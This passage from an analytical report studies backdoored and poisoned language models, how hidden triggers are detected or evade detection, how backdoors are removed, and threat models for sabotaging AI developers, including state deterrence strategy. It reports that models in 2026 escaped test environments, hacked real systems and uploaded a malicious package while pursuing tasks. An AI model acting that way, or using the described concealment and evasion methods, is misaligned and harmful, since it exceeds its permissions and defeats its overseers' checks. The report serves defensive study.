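Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak evidence that one of their own backdoored models had memorised its training examples. Their method instead uses *activations*, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary requests. Those requests are unlikely to include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour. The researchers then give both models a wide range of other requests and rank the requests by how much the two models' activations differ.

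The method can point to a trigger's subject even if nobody guesses the exact trigger. One test model produced a Voldemort quotation when a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter, and the method ranked requests close to that subject towards the top of its list. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the better of two versions of the method scored 0.78, against 0.18 for a random order. For a backdoor with a fixed marker like the one in Microsoft's test, it scored 0.40, against 0.17 for a random order. The researchers had included a few groups of requests close to the triggers because they expected any large collection to contain some. A defender's collection might contain none if the trigger is obscure.

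A trigger's internal traces are easier to find when the researcher already has examples of the trigger. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) compared a backdoored model of 360 million weights with the original and looked for internal features that responded to the trigger. The best feature responded to a quarter of the triggered inputs and to no untriggered ones. A quarter was the highest possible score, because Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5 per cent of inputs where it responded most strongly, and 20 per cent of the inputs had the trigger. The figure therefore does not show that the method misses most triggers. The more serious limitation is that Kumar used labelled triggered inputs to choose the feature, and a defender facing an unknown backdoor has none.

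Qin, Hua and colleagues started from a known harmful action and tried to reconstruct the trigger, which depended on meaning. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Weight analysis has also improved since TrojAI, at least for small models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) subtracts a trusted original's weights from the suspect model's and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. Harmless fine-tuning also affects some tokens more than others, so Khilar compares each token's score with its scores in several clean fine-tuned versions of the same model. In all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, the token that stood out most was part of the trigger.

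Khilar then designed attacks against the detection method. The most effective penalised the telltale pattern during training. The method failed on both models trained this way, at every penalty strength tried, and the backdoor still worked every time. The 14 successes came from two models with fewer than 400 million weights each. According to Khilar, another weight-based method separated poisoned from clean models perfectly at 1.5 billion weights but did much worse at 7 billion, where it ranked a randomly chosen poisoned model as more suspicious than a clean one only 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

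### What 13 clean models can show

Zero false alarms among 13 clean models does not mean that false alarms are rare. If a scanner wrongly flags a proportion p of clean models, the chance that it flags none of 13 is (1 − p)^13. With p at 20 per cent, that is

0.8^13 ≈ 0.055.

A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still pass this test about once in 18 tries. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the result rules out only false-alarm rates above about 21 per cent.

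The difference matters when corrupted models are rare. Suppose a public repository holds 100,000 models, 100 of them poisoned, and the scanner finds 88 per cent of the poisoned ones.

| False-alarm rate | Clean models flagged | Poisoned models flagged | Poisoned share of all flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19,980 | 88 | 0.4% |
| 1% | 999 | 88 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 88 | 47% |

Even at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, more than nine in ten flagged models would be clean. Microsoft would have to scan about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm to show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1 per cent.

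The actual false-alarm rate is probably far below 20 per cent. In the fixed-sentence test, the scanner raises an alarm only if a short string makes the model give much the same answer to unrelated questions, which should rarely happen with a clean model. The scanner also reports the string, so an analyst can try it and dismiss a false alarm within minutes, which would take much more work with only a suspicion score.

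A working trigger does not prove an attack either. Reese and colleagues found that models develop "natural" trojans by learning false shortcuts, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds. An attacker can exploit these weaknesses without having planted them. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) argues that every trained neural network contains internal directions that can serve as backdoors. An organisation should fix such a weakness whatever its origin, but a government that wants to blame another state needs evidence that the state planted it.

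### Backdoors that no inspection can find

Some backdoors are provably undetectable under certain assumptions. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a program for approving loans. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few unimportant digits, without the bank finding out.

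Their first construction works for any classifier. The company adds a hidden check that changes the model's decision if certain digits of the application form a valid digital signature. To find an input on which the altered model differs from the original, the bank would have to forge a signature, which cryptographers believe no efficient program can do. This protects the backdoor against *black-box* testing, in which the auditor can only submit inputs and see the results. An auditor who looked inside the model might notice the added check.

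The other constructions are also secure against *white-box* inspection, in which the auditor sees every weight and all the training data. The company follows the agreed training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers. Without the secret key, distinguishing the altered numbers from truly random ones would require solving mathematical problems that researchers believe are intractable.

The white-box proofs cover only two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer of random weights. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the proofs require weights drawn from a known random distribution. A language model has many layers, and nobody can describe the distribution of its trained weights as simply. The paper also reports that later researchers extended the result to language models using indistinguishability obfuscation,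 a form of encryption for programs that is still impractical.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves a stronger result for a large class of deep feedforward networks, in which information passes through the layers in one direction. The backdoored and clean models are so close statistically that even an auditor with unlimited computing power could not reliably tell them apart. However, the backdoor only lets the attacker find very different inputs that the network maps to nearly the same output. This might fool a face-matching system, but it would not make an agent run a command of the attacker's choice.

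In all these constructions, the attacker controls the training or the weights. According to *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), an attacker who only supplies poisoned data cannot hide a trigger this well. The proof treats the trigger as a rule that separates triggered inputs from ordinary ones. The poisoning fails if this rule is too hard to learn from examples. If a model can learn it from poisoned examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it too by running the same training.

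Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the trigger depended on a simple secret, the attacker and the defender improved together as the number of examples grew. When the secret was hard to learn, neither did better than chance.

The proof assumes the defender has a set of inputs already labelled as triggered or not, which real defenders usually lack. Kaneko acknowledges that such examples can be hard to get when the trigger is rare or disguised. The result means that no cryptographic barrier protects a backdoor planted through poisoned labels, but it doesn't provide a way to find such a backdoor.

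The theorems imply that a customer who can only query a supplier's model can never be certain it is clean, whatever tests they run. For language models trained in the usual way, nobody has proved that a practical backdoor can escape an auditor with access to the weights. But an insider who edits the weights directly has more options than someone who poisons web pages. Kaneko cites a 2024 construction by Draguns and colleagues that writes a cryptographic check into the weights, so an auditor cannot work out the trigger.

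Goldwasser and colleagues also consider ways to neutralise a backdoor without detecting it. A training company could supply a mathematical proof that it had followed the agreed procedure. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers, and producing it would take considerably more computation than the training. Adding random noise to each input can disrupt a trigger, but only if the defender knows roughly how much the trigger changes the input. The signature-based backdoor can survive further training.

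### Rolling back, retraining and removal

The easiest way to recover is to return to a clean copy. After a model swap or a late edit to the weights, an operator with a signed copy can reload it in minutes. If the poison was in the post-training data, the developer can go back to the pretrained checkpoint and repeat the later stages with other data.

Rolling back is much less useful when the poison was in the pretraining data. If 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random through that data, training will reach the first one, on average, after 0.4 per cent of the run. Checkpoints from before that point are too little trained to be of much use. Later checkpoints were trained on fewer poisoned documents than the finished model, but the developer would have to establish whether the backdoor had already formed.

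Retraining from the beginning avoids that uncertainty but is expensive. A common rule of thumb is six arithmetic operations per weight for each training token, so a model with a trillion weights, trained on 20 trillion tokens, would take about 1.2 × 10^26 operations. If each chip performs 400 trillion operations a second in practice, 100,000 chips would need 35 days. At the two dollars per chip-hour assumed earlier, that would cost about $170 million, not counting post-training or the income lost during the delay. Models that use only some of their weights for each token cost less to train.

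The developer also has to remove the poison before retraining, or the new model will learn the same backdoor. A scanner like Microsoft's could be most valuable at this stage. Once the developer knows a trigger, they can find the documents that contain it with a simple text search, then use provenance records to trace where those documents came from and what else came from the same source. Poison like Phantom Transfer contains no telltale words, so the developer would have to discard everything from the suspect supplier.

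Removing a backdoor from the existing weights would be far cheaper than retraining, but nobody has a reliable way to do it. According to Reese and colleagues, removing a backdoor completely without damaging normal performance is an unsolved scientific problem. The methods tested in TrojAI could reduce the threat but left defenders unsure whether a backdoor remained. Ordinary safety training can also fail to remove a backdoor, as it did in the sleeper-agent experiments.

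The part of a model that reveals a backdoor may not be the part that produces it. After identifying a trigger from the weights, Khilar restored all the weights the method had examined to their original values, but the backdoor still worked 97 per cent of the time. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger, and found that some internal features identified the trigger almost perfectly but did not control the switch. Suppressing certain other features did stop it, so targeted removal may be possible once researchers understand how a particular backdoor works. However, the study tested only a simple behaviour, and the researchers already knew the triggers.

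Testing whether a backdoor has been removed also takes a lot of work. If a model behaves well on 3,000 triggered requests, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that the backdoor works less than once in 1,000 tries. That rate could still be enough for an attacker whose trigger appears in thousands of requests a day. The test also covers only the triggers the developer knows about.

A developer may keep using a model it cannot fully trust, while monitoring it and blocking harmful actions. Banerjee and Aarne call this approach *AI control*. A separate program could, for example, refuse any upload to an unknown address, regardless of any justification in the model's output. This limits what an agent can do on a network, but offers little protection against bad advice or a subtle flaw in code, because nobody can write a simple rule that recognises them.

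### What the model produced in the meantime

Replacing a corrupted model does not repair its earlier work. Banerjee and Aarne describe a fictional case set in 2028, in which Chinese intelligence poisons a leading coding agent so that it adds subtle flaws to American software. The developer discovers this nine months after release. By then the agent has written nearly all new code in the country. Companies cannot tell which parts are safe, so they end up rewriting years of work.

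Good records could make the clean-up much smaller. If investigators know the trigger and companies have kept the requests they sent to the agent, reviewers can start with code the agent wrote when the trigger was present. This would help a great deal if the trigger were the name of one government agency, but much less in the fictional case, where it is any sign of an American software environment. Companies that kept no records would have to review all the code the agent wrote.

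A corrupted model may also have helped to train its successors, since developers often use one model's answers as training data for another. Phantom Transfer shows that a preference can pass from one model to another through text that looks harmless, even after filtering. In that experiment, the researchers had told the first model to hold the preference. A backdoor is less certain to spread this way, especially if its trigger never appeared while the model was writing the training data. A cautious developer would still suspect any later model trained on the corrupted model's answers.

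Agents save notes for later use, install add-ons and change files, so a clean replacement model may read a malicious instruction that the old one saved. Matsuoka warns that backups can restore contaminated material, and that an agent with access to the backup system can damage the backups. An organisation therefore needs backups that its agents cannot alter, including some made before the compromise. Restoring an old backup also discards the legitimate work done since it was made.

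For an AI developer, the lost work may include research. A team that used a corrupted model to judge experiments, or ran them on machines a saboteur had accessed, may have dropped good ideas because of false results. It would have to identify and rerun those experiments, but few teams keep detailed records of abandoned ideas.

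## What an operation would require, and how far the Stuxnet comparison holds

Anyone planning to sabotage an AI developer faces the same tasks as the makers of Stuxnet and fast16. They have to get in, understand the target, confine the damage to it, hide the attack, find out whether it worked and avoid blame. Some of these tasks are easier with a model than at Natanz, and others are harder.

### Getting in

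The control systems at Natanz had no internet connection, so the attackers needed a mole or a contractor's infected laptop. An AI developer sells its model over the internet and gives many employees and suppliers some access to its systems. RAND (2024) counted 38 ways an attacker could try to steal a model's weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. Most would also work for a saboteur. Some are cheap, such as using a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

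RAND also defined five security levels (SL) according to the attackers each should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | amateurs |
| SL2 | professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| SL3 | crime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | leading state hacking groups in most of their standard operations |
| SL5 | the most capable states in their top-priority operations |

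The attack on Natanz was almost certainly a top-priority operation, so a developer would need security level 5 (SL5) to withstand its equivalent. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It requires a network with no outside connections and is meant to give developers the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that private companies cannot reach SL5 alone, because they lack a government's counterintelligence capabilities and have little commercial reason to pay for protection that mostly benefits the public.

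Developers don't publish their current security level, according to *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at about SL3, which should stop criminals but not states. Anthropic's own statements fit this estimate. The blogger Zvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company now requires protection against insiders and recommends SL4 for the industry. Anthropic has set a July 2027 target for hardening its systems against attempts to compromise its weights or training. In November 2026 it postponed pretraining its next model, partly to "improve the security guarding its model weights", according to its chief executive, quoted by Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Anthropic therefore probably does not consider itself safe from the best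 attackers.

An incident in April 2026 shows how suppliers can weaken a developer's security. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an access key and used Anthropic models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, then among the company's most capable. The route stayed open for several weeks. Nobody took weights or breached the core networks, and such a key lets someone query a model but not change it. However, data-labelling companies also produce material that models learn from, so a dishonest contractor might be able to change a model without breaking in.

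Poisoning public text requires no intrusion either, and nothing comparable was possible at Natanz. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that even a filter that caught 99.9 per cent of poisoned documents would only raise the number an attacker must plant from 250 to 250,000. That would still be just 0.0003 per cent of the text in a training set of 100 trillion tokens. But 250 documents were enough only for a very simple backdoor, and poisoning from outside cannot stop a training run or spoil a particular experiment. Doing either still requires intrusion, which is probably easier at today's developers than it was at Natanz.

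### Whether AI makes access cheaper

In the summer of 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped from internal test environments, and some hacked real systems while trying to complete a task, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, adds that models hacked the repository Hugging Face and that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to Python's public software library. Both targets matter to a saboteur because someone who can change files on a model repository can swap models, and attackers used a malicious Python package against PyTorch's users in 2022.

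These incidents are strong evidence that hacking skill has become easier to obtain. They don't show how much it would cost to break into a leading developer, whose staff can use the same models to find and fix flaws. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, expects AI to help especially those attackers with fewer resources. This is plausible because the strongest states have less to gain. RAND points out that they reuse tools and infrastructure they have already paid for, so each additional operation costs them far less than it would a newcomer.

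The operation would take substantial effort even with easier access. The makers of Stuxnet and fast16 spent more effort understanding their targets than breaking in.

### Why protection against theft does not ensure integrity

RAND's levels cover only the theft and copying of weights. The 2024 report explicitly excludes attacks on integrity and availability, and it omits data poisoning because it is of little use to someone stealing weights. Company policies have also emphasized theft. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes its security standard as protecting weights from being "illicitly obtained", and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* again gives theft as its example.

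Some defences against theft do nothing against sabotage. From SL4 upwards, RAND recommends hardware that limits how fast data can leave the machines holding the weights. At one megabit per second, a thief would need about six months to copy a 2-terabyte model. A saboteur needs to send data in, not out, and much less of it. Zeng and colleagues planted a backdoor in a model of 8 billion weights by editing seven neurons. If each neuron has about 12,000 weights, as is typical at that size, the edit is about 170 kilobytes and would take less than two seconds to send at the same speed.

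Other measures protect against both theft and alteration. Requiring two people to approve any access to the weights makes it harder for a lone insider to steal or alter them. RAND's SL3 also includes frequent comparisons of a system's configuration with a trusted baseline, which could expose tampered software.

More recent proposals deal with integrity directly. In June, Anthropic (2026) recommended a framework for regulating advanced AI that counts malicious modification of a model's weights as a critical safety incident, alongside theft. The draft SL5 standard covers confidentiality, integrity and availability. But a network with no outside connections still has to take in training data, much as Natanz had to let in contractors. Thiergart and colleagues require developers to hold outside data in a separate area while programs and people check it, but admit that the best available checks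 are not good enough against a sophisticated attacker. A developer that fully met the draft standard could therefore still train on poisoned text.

### Knowing the target

Langner concluded that Stuxnet's makers must have tested it on working centrifuges filled with uranium gas. An attacker targeting an openly available model has a much easier task, because they can download an exact copy and rehearse on it as often as they like. To do this with a private model, they would first have to steal the weights.

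A private training run is harder to study. A saboteur who wants to spoil the right experiments has to know what the researchers are testing and why. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* explains that this knowledge is spread across code, documents, conversations, experimental systems and people's heads. Some of it can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen, so a developer will find it hard to keep all of it secret. But because the knowledge is so scattered, an outsider will also find it hard to assemble a complete and current picture.

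Training software also changes quickly. The makers of fast16 wrote rules for nine or ten builds of two commercial programs, apparently over several years. A developer's engineers edit their training code all the time, and any edit could disable an attack that depends on a precise sequence of instructions. A saboteur could avoid this by interfering with something more stable, such as the data or the widely used software that the training code runs on, though the attack would lose some precision.

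CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argued in an earlier study of machine learning in cyber defence that attackers may need to get deep into a target's network long before they strike. They could study the system during development to find a flaw, or sabotage the process to create one. CSET called this forecast speculative, but it fits the ByteDance case, in which an insider knew from daily work which programs to stop. A public model is easier to understand than Natanz was, but a private training run is probably about as hard.

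### Confining the damage

Stuxnet reached roughly 100,000 computers but interfered with machinery only if it found the equipment it was designed to target. A popular model is harder to attack selectively because it may have users in dozens of countries, including the attacker's own, and other companies build products on it. *When AI Turns Against the Machine* (Pleasants, 2026) treats this reach as an advantage, since a single backdoor passes to every application built on the model. That suits an attacker who wants to do as much harm as possible, but a state that wants to hurt one rival would also endanger its allies and its own companies.

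Poisoned web pages are even less selective, because any developer may collect them. A government could privately tell its own developers which pages to leave out, but every person it told could reveal the operation.

An attacker can limit the harm with a narrow trigger, such as the name of an agency or a kind of software that only the target uses. Interference with a training run is easier to confine, since it delays only that developer. This could matter more in future, because Thiergart and colleagues expect the most advanced models to be worth more for internal research than for serving customers. If a developer kept such a model to itself, an attacker could harm the developer without harming the public, at least until the research led to products.

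### Hiding the effect

Developers measure their models far more closely than Iran could observe its centrifuges. They record the loss at every checkpoint, run many benchmarks and compare the results with forecasts. Outsiders also run independent tests. Johnson reports that Anthropic has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models, which also creates more accounts that an attacker could try to take over.

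Test scores come from software, so an intruder could falsify them much as Stuxnet falsified pressure readings. The falsification would work only inside the affected system, however. SentinelLABS noted that an independent calculation would have differed from fast16's corrupted results. Similarly, a developer who ran a saved checkpoint on a clean machine would get its true score.

This kind of check reveals false scores, but not whether the model should have been better. An engineer simulating an explosion can compare the result with established physics or a physical experiment, but a developer training a new model has only a forecast of how well it should do. New methods often fall short of forecasts for reasons other than sabotage. Modest sabotage could therefore go unnoticed, though the harm would be modest too.

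Backdoors in AI models are easier to hide than anything done at Natanz. Stuxnet had an effect only when centrifuges broke or wore out, and engineers could count the broken ones. A backdoor can achieve its purpose in a single response to a single user, and no measurement changes before that response.

### Restoring what was lost

The most obvious difference from Natanz is that developers can restore weights from a copy, while broken centrifuges have to be replaced. This difference is smaller than it looks because Iran had replacements in storage, so its lasting loss was time. A developer with a clean copy might lose only minutes, but one that had to repeat the pretraining of a very large model might lose 35 days and $170 million, by the estimate given earlier.

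Such a loss would be a poor return on an operation that cost close to $1 billion, unless the month itself was valuable. An attacker who wants lasting results has more reason to target research conclusions or customers' code, because restoring a clean copy of the weights does not repair them.

Pleasants describes a hardware attack that would be closer to Stuxnet. The software that assigns work to chips relies on reports of how busy and how hot each machine is. An attacker who falsified those reports could make the software send more work to machines that are already too hot, while the average for the whole cluster looked normal. Pleasants cites no case of this. Because chips have built-in protection against overheating, the attack would probably slow training and leave engineers unsure why.

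### Confirming that it worked

The attackers at Natanz could learn something about their effect from public documents, because international inspectors regularly reported how many centrifuges were installed and how many were enriching uranium. Nobody publishes a comparable count of failed training runs. A saboteur trying to slow a developer down would need ongoing inside information, and even then could not easily tell what the developer would have achieved without the sabotage. A disappointing new model could result from sabotage or from an ordinary mistake.

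An attacker who has put a backdoor in a publicly available model can test it by entering the trigger and checking the response. This is far easier than any test Stuxnet's operators could run. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the test may leave a record of the trigger and the account that sent it, but an attacker can download an open model and test it privately.

### Avoiding blame

Pleasants argues that attacks on AI systems are easy to deny, because a sabotaged model that approves defective parts looks much like one with an ordinary fault. This is true as long as the victim suspects nothing, but keeping the attacker's identity secret for years is harder than hiding the cause during the attack. Pleasants's main example of such methods is the 2022 attack on Ukraine's power grid, which the article attributes to a numbered unit of Russian military intelligence.

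Neither Stuxnet nor fast16 stayed anonymous in practice. SecurityWeek states as fact that the United States and Israel created Stuxnet, although neither government has formally accepted responsibility. Schneier (2026), in *Fast16 Malware*, thinks a state almost certainly made fast16, and that it was probably the United States. In both cases, analysts had a large body of unusual code to study and could infer from the target which countries had a motive.

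Poisoned text contains less evidence of this kind, and a state could use a movement such as Poison Fountain as cover. An attack from inside the network leaves login records and tools, like any ordinary intrusion. A backdoor's purpose can also reveal its owner. If an agent sends passwords to a server, investigators can look into who rented it. If a model favours one government, that government becomes a suspect, although a third country might have planted the backdoor to cast suspicion on it. An attacker who poisons public text should find it easier to avoid blame than Stuxnet's makers did, but one who breaks in has no clear advantage over them.

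### Which precedent is closer

Fast16 is the closer precedent for interfering with a training run. SentinelLABS calls it the first documented case of strategic sabotage against "ultra-expensive computing workloads", a description that also fits pretraining. It made its victims' results unreliable without breaking any machines. A saboteur who distorted an AI developer's experiments would likewise need every machine to give the same wrong answer, and would hope that the developer trusted the results and drew the wrong conclusion.

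The comparison is limited because Fast16 interfered with finished programs that gave predictable answers to a few specialists, whereas training produces a new model that many people then test and use. Stuxnet remains the better guide in one respect. Its makers deliberately did less damage than they could have, and anyone who sabotages a closely watched training run would have to do the same.

Neither case closely resembles model subversion. A closer parallel is the SolarWinds operation, in which Russian intelligence hid a backdoor in an update to a popular network-management program in 2020. About 18,000 customers installed it, but the intruders exploited only about 100 companies and nine US federal agencies. A backdoored model could likewise reach many users and be used against only a few. The important difference is that investigators could find and remove the malicious code in the SolarWinds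 update.

### Who might do it

Banerjee and Aarne rank states as the most likely attackers. States have strong motives, large budgets and a record of sabotaging nuclear and industrial systems, though the risk of exposure and retaliation restrains them. Banerjee and Aarne rank insiders next, as moderately likely attackers. They rate terrorists as moderately likely to try but less likely to succeed, and include AI systems with their own goals as possible future attackers. They leave out criminals because they see little money in corrupting a model.

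The ranking depends heavily on the type of attack. Banerjee and Aarne thought states were unlikely to sabotage models at the level of AI they were writing about, since AI was not yet essential to developing weapons, but they expected this to change. States already have a clear motive for subversion, because a backdoor in a coding agent could give them access to many foreign systems at once.

Insiders should rank higher as a threat when the attack involves interfering with training, as the ByteDance case suggests. They avoid the two hardest steps, getting in and learning how the system works. Senior executives could do more harm than other insiders, since they can often override security rules. Banerjee and Aarne cite Volkswagen among their examples of concentrated power without accountability. The company's engine software detected official emissions tests and cleaned the exhaust properly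 only during them, much as a backdoored model behaves well under evaluation.

The case for leaving out criminals is now weak. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that criminals could profit by biasing models that investors rely on and trading ahead of the bias, but consider this too difficult. Agents offer a simpler way to profit. The SilentCall agents uploaded users' credentials to the attacker, and criminals already steal and sell credentials. Criminals could also put a backdoored model in a public repository without attacking a leading developer. Hershkovitz includes criminals, corporate competitors and attackers with few resources among the plausible poisoners because poisoning may not require an intrusion.

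Banerjee and Aarne's list omits activists, although Poison Fountain has openly called for corrupting training data. Activists are more likely to attempt this than terrorists, for whom a poisoned dataset would be a slow and uncertain weapon, but they have shown little sign of being able to do much damage.

AI systems are a stronger candidate than they were when Banerjee and Aarne wrote. The models that escaped their test environments in 2026 showed that a model can obtain access nobody meant it to have. They were pursuing tasks people had given them, and Johnson does not suggest that they tried to corrupt other models. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned or compromised model as a kind of insider, but their first draft contains no measures specifically for such a model.

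### The public record

Hershkovitz describes four prominent cases of data poisoning, and none is a confirmed state operation that corrupted a rival's model. In 2016, users got Microsoft's Tay chatbot to produce offensive messages. Two cases come from research. One study examined how Wikipedia and a public image dataset could be poisoned, and the other examined how altered patient data could mislead a program that recommends doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. The fourth case, the pro-Kremlin Pravda network, comes closest to such an operation, but nobody has established that it changed a particular model's behaviour through training.

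Others who warn of state attacks do not document one either. Pleasants calls Chinese research into such methods "plausibly underway" but cites no operation, and the real attack that Banerjee and Aarne describe was carried out by Pliny the Liberator, a lone researcher.

How much this silence means depends on how likely an operation would be to become public. Suppose someone thinks it as likely as not that a state has corrupted a rival's model, and that such an operation would have had a 10 per cent chance of coming to light by now. If none has, the probability falls only from 50 per cent to

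(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 0.47, or 47 per cent.

If an attack was initially thought 50 per cent likely to have happened, and would have had a 90 per cent chance of coming to light, the absence of any public report lowers that probability to about 9 per cent. The lack of reports is therefore good evidence that no state has destroyed a leading company's model or crippled its service for weeks, because customers would have noticed, but it is very little evidence against a backdoor that has been used twice.

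For covert operations by states, the lower figure is more realistic. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public. Fast16 stayed out of public view for more than 20 years, while large language models have been attractive targets for perhaps four. Symantec does not know whether a modern version of fast16 exists.

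The lack of a confirmed case also cannot support the claim that skilled attackers are already carrying out such operations undetected, because there would be no confirmed cases if there were no operations either. Better evidence may come from old models. Anyone can keep a copy of an openly available model and examine it again when detection methods improve, as SentinelLABS did with fast16. For private models, this is possible only if the developer keeps the weights and lets others examine them.

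## Model sabotage in state strategy and law

Strategists and military lawyers have openly argued for sabotaging rivals' AI, though there is no confirmed case of a state doing it. The best-known proposal would use the threat of sabotage to discourage a race to *superintelligence*, AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A narrower proposal is to poison the data that an enemy's reconnaissance and targeting systems rely on.

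### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) set out the first proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a US research organisation. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack.

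The argument has four premises. A state would find a rival's superintelligence intolerable, because the rival might use it to dominate everyone else or lose control of it. The state could detect the project. It could disable the project before it was finished. The rival, expecting this, would not try to build one.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the possible responses as a ladder, on which a state climbs only as far as it needs to.

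| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Espionage | finding out what a rival is building and where it is vulnerable |
| Covert sabotage | insiders tamper with weights or training data, or hackers quietly degrade a training run |
| Open cyberattack | disrupting a data centre's cooling or power supply |
| Physical strike | destroying data centres |
| Broader hostilities | threatening targets that have nothing to do with AI |

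"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already describes the position of the leading AI powers. The paper also recommends MAIM as a policy and proposes measures to make the threats of sabotage clearer and less likely to start a war.

### Fear of a rival's superintelligence

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the leading country would gain a decisive advantage. When they wrote, China was about six months behind the United States. They argue that progress might stay gradual, that the follower could steal the leader's model, and that nuclear forces could probably survive an AI-assisted first strike.

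In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that a short lead could become overwhelming once AI systems do AI research without people, a process they call an intelligence recursion. If research then ran ten times faster, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old speed.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND essay from early 2026, Mazarr expects progress to come in many small steps, unevenly across fields. Because discoveries need testing and products need factories, an advantage in AI would take years to become a military advantage. Mazarr also reports that neither the American nor the Chinese government seems to expect a sudden defeat. American officials assume they are ahead, and most Chinese experts see a gradual contest in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model.

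Governments could still act on a mistaken fear. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) points out that foreign leaders may become extremely worried about a decisive advantage even if it remains deeply uncertain whether one is technically possible. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think the opposite mistake is also likely. Leaders with no experience of superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction, which would make a preventive attack less likely but also lead them to underestimate the danger of losing control.

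David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, asks why nobody has yet seen threats or sabotage beyond export controls. Saboteurs would hide their work, so the lack of visible sabotage proves little about whether governments think as the first premise requires. The lack of open threats is better evidence that they do not yet think this way, because a threat has to reach the other side to have any effect.

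### Seeing it coming

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that spies would probably watch the wrong things. They can count chips and data centres, but a new algorithm may matter more and can't be photographed. In January 2025 DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a strong model built with much less hardware than its US rivals used. Arnold adds that a breakthrough could come too quickly for a response, that research is spread over many laboratories, and that the spying needed to watch a rival could cause a crisis or look like theft.

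Errors in either direction could be disastrous. In one of Arnold's examples, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service and mistakes this for a push towards superintelligence. Suppose that in any year there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival really is making such a push, and that intelligence agencies would detect a real one 90 per cent of the time but raise a false alarm in 10 per cent of other years. The chance that an alarm is correct is then

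(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.32.

Two in three alarms would be false. A government that knew this would want to wait for more information, but it might attack anyway if it feared permanent defeat. Its rival could foresee that attack and strike first.

The states would also have to agree on what to watch for. Hendrycks has named one red line, thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. Abecassis objects that laboratories will approach it gradually, so no single step will seem to justify an attack. A model built to be better at programming will also be better at AI research, whatever its developer intended. Rendall and colleagues think AI engineers' heavy use of coding agents may already be an early stage of this automation. An outsider would find it very hard to tell whether people still do a tenth of the work or none of it.

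Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. The state could instead threaten targets that are easier to see, such as other industries, but that would be blackmail and would carry a much greater risk of war.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections have a recursion taking months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to react. They also deny that deterrence needs exact limits. Their example is that American generals have said they might answer a severe cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without specifying how severe, and no one has taken down the US power grid. The example is weak because a rival has many other reasons not to black out the United States in peacetime.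 A national blackout would also be obvious to everyone, whereas an automated research programme could continue for months without outsiders recognising it. Their better point is that poor information would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM.

### Stopping the project

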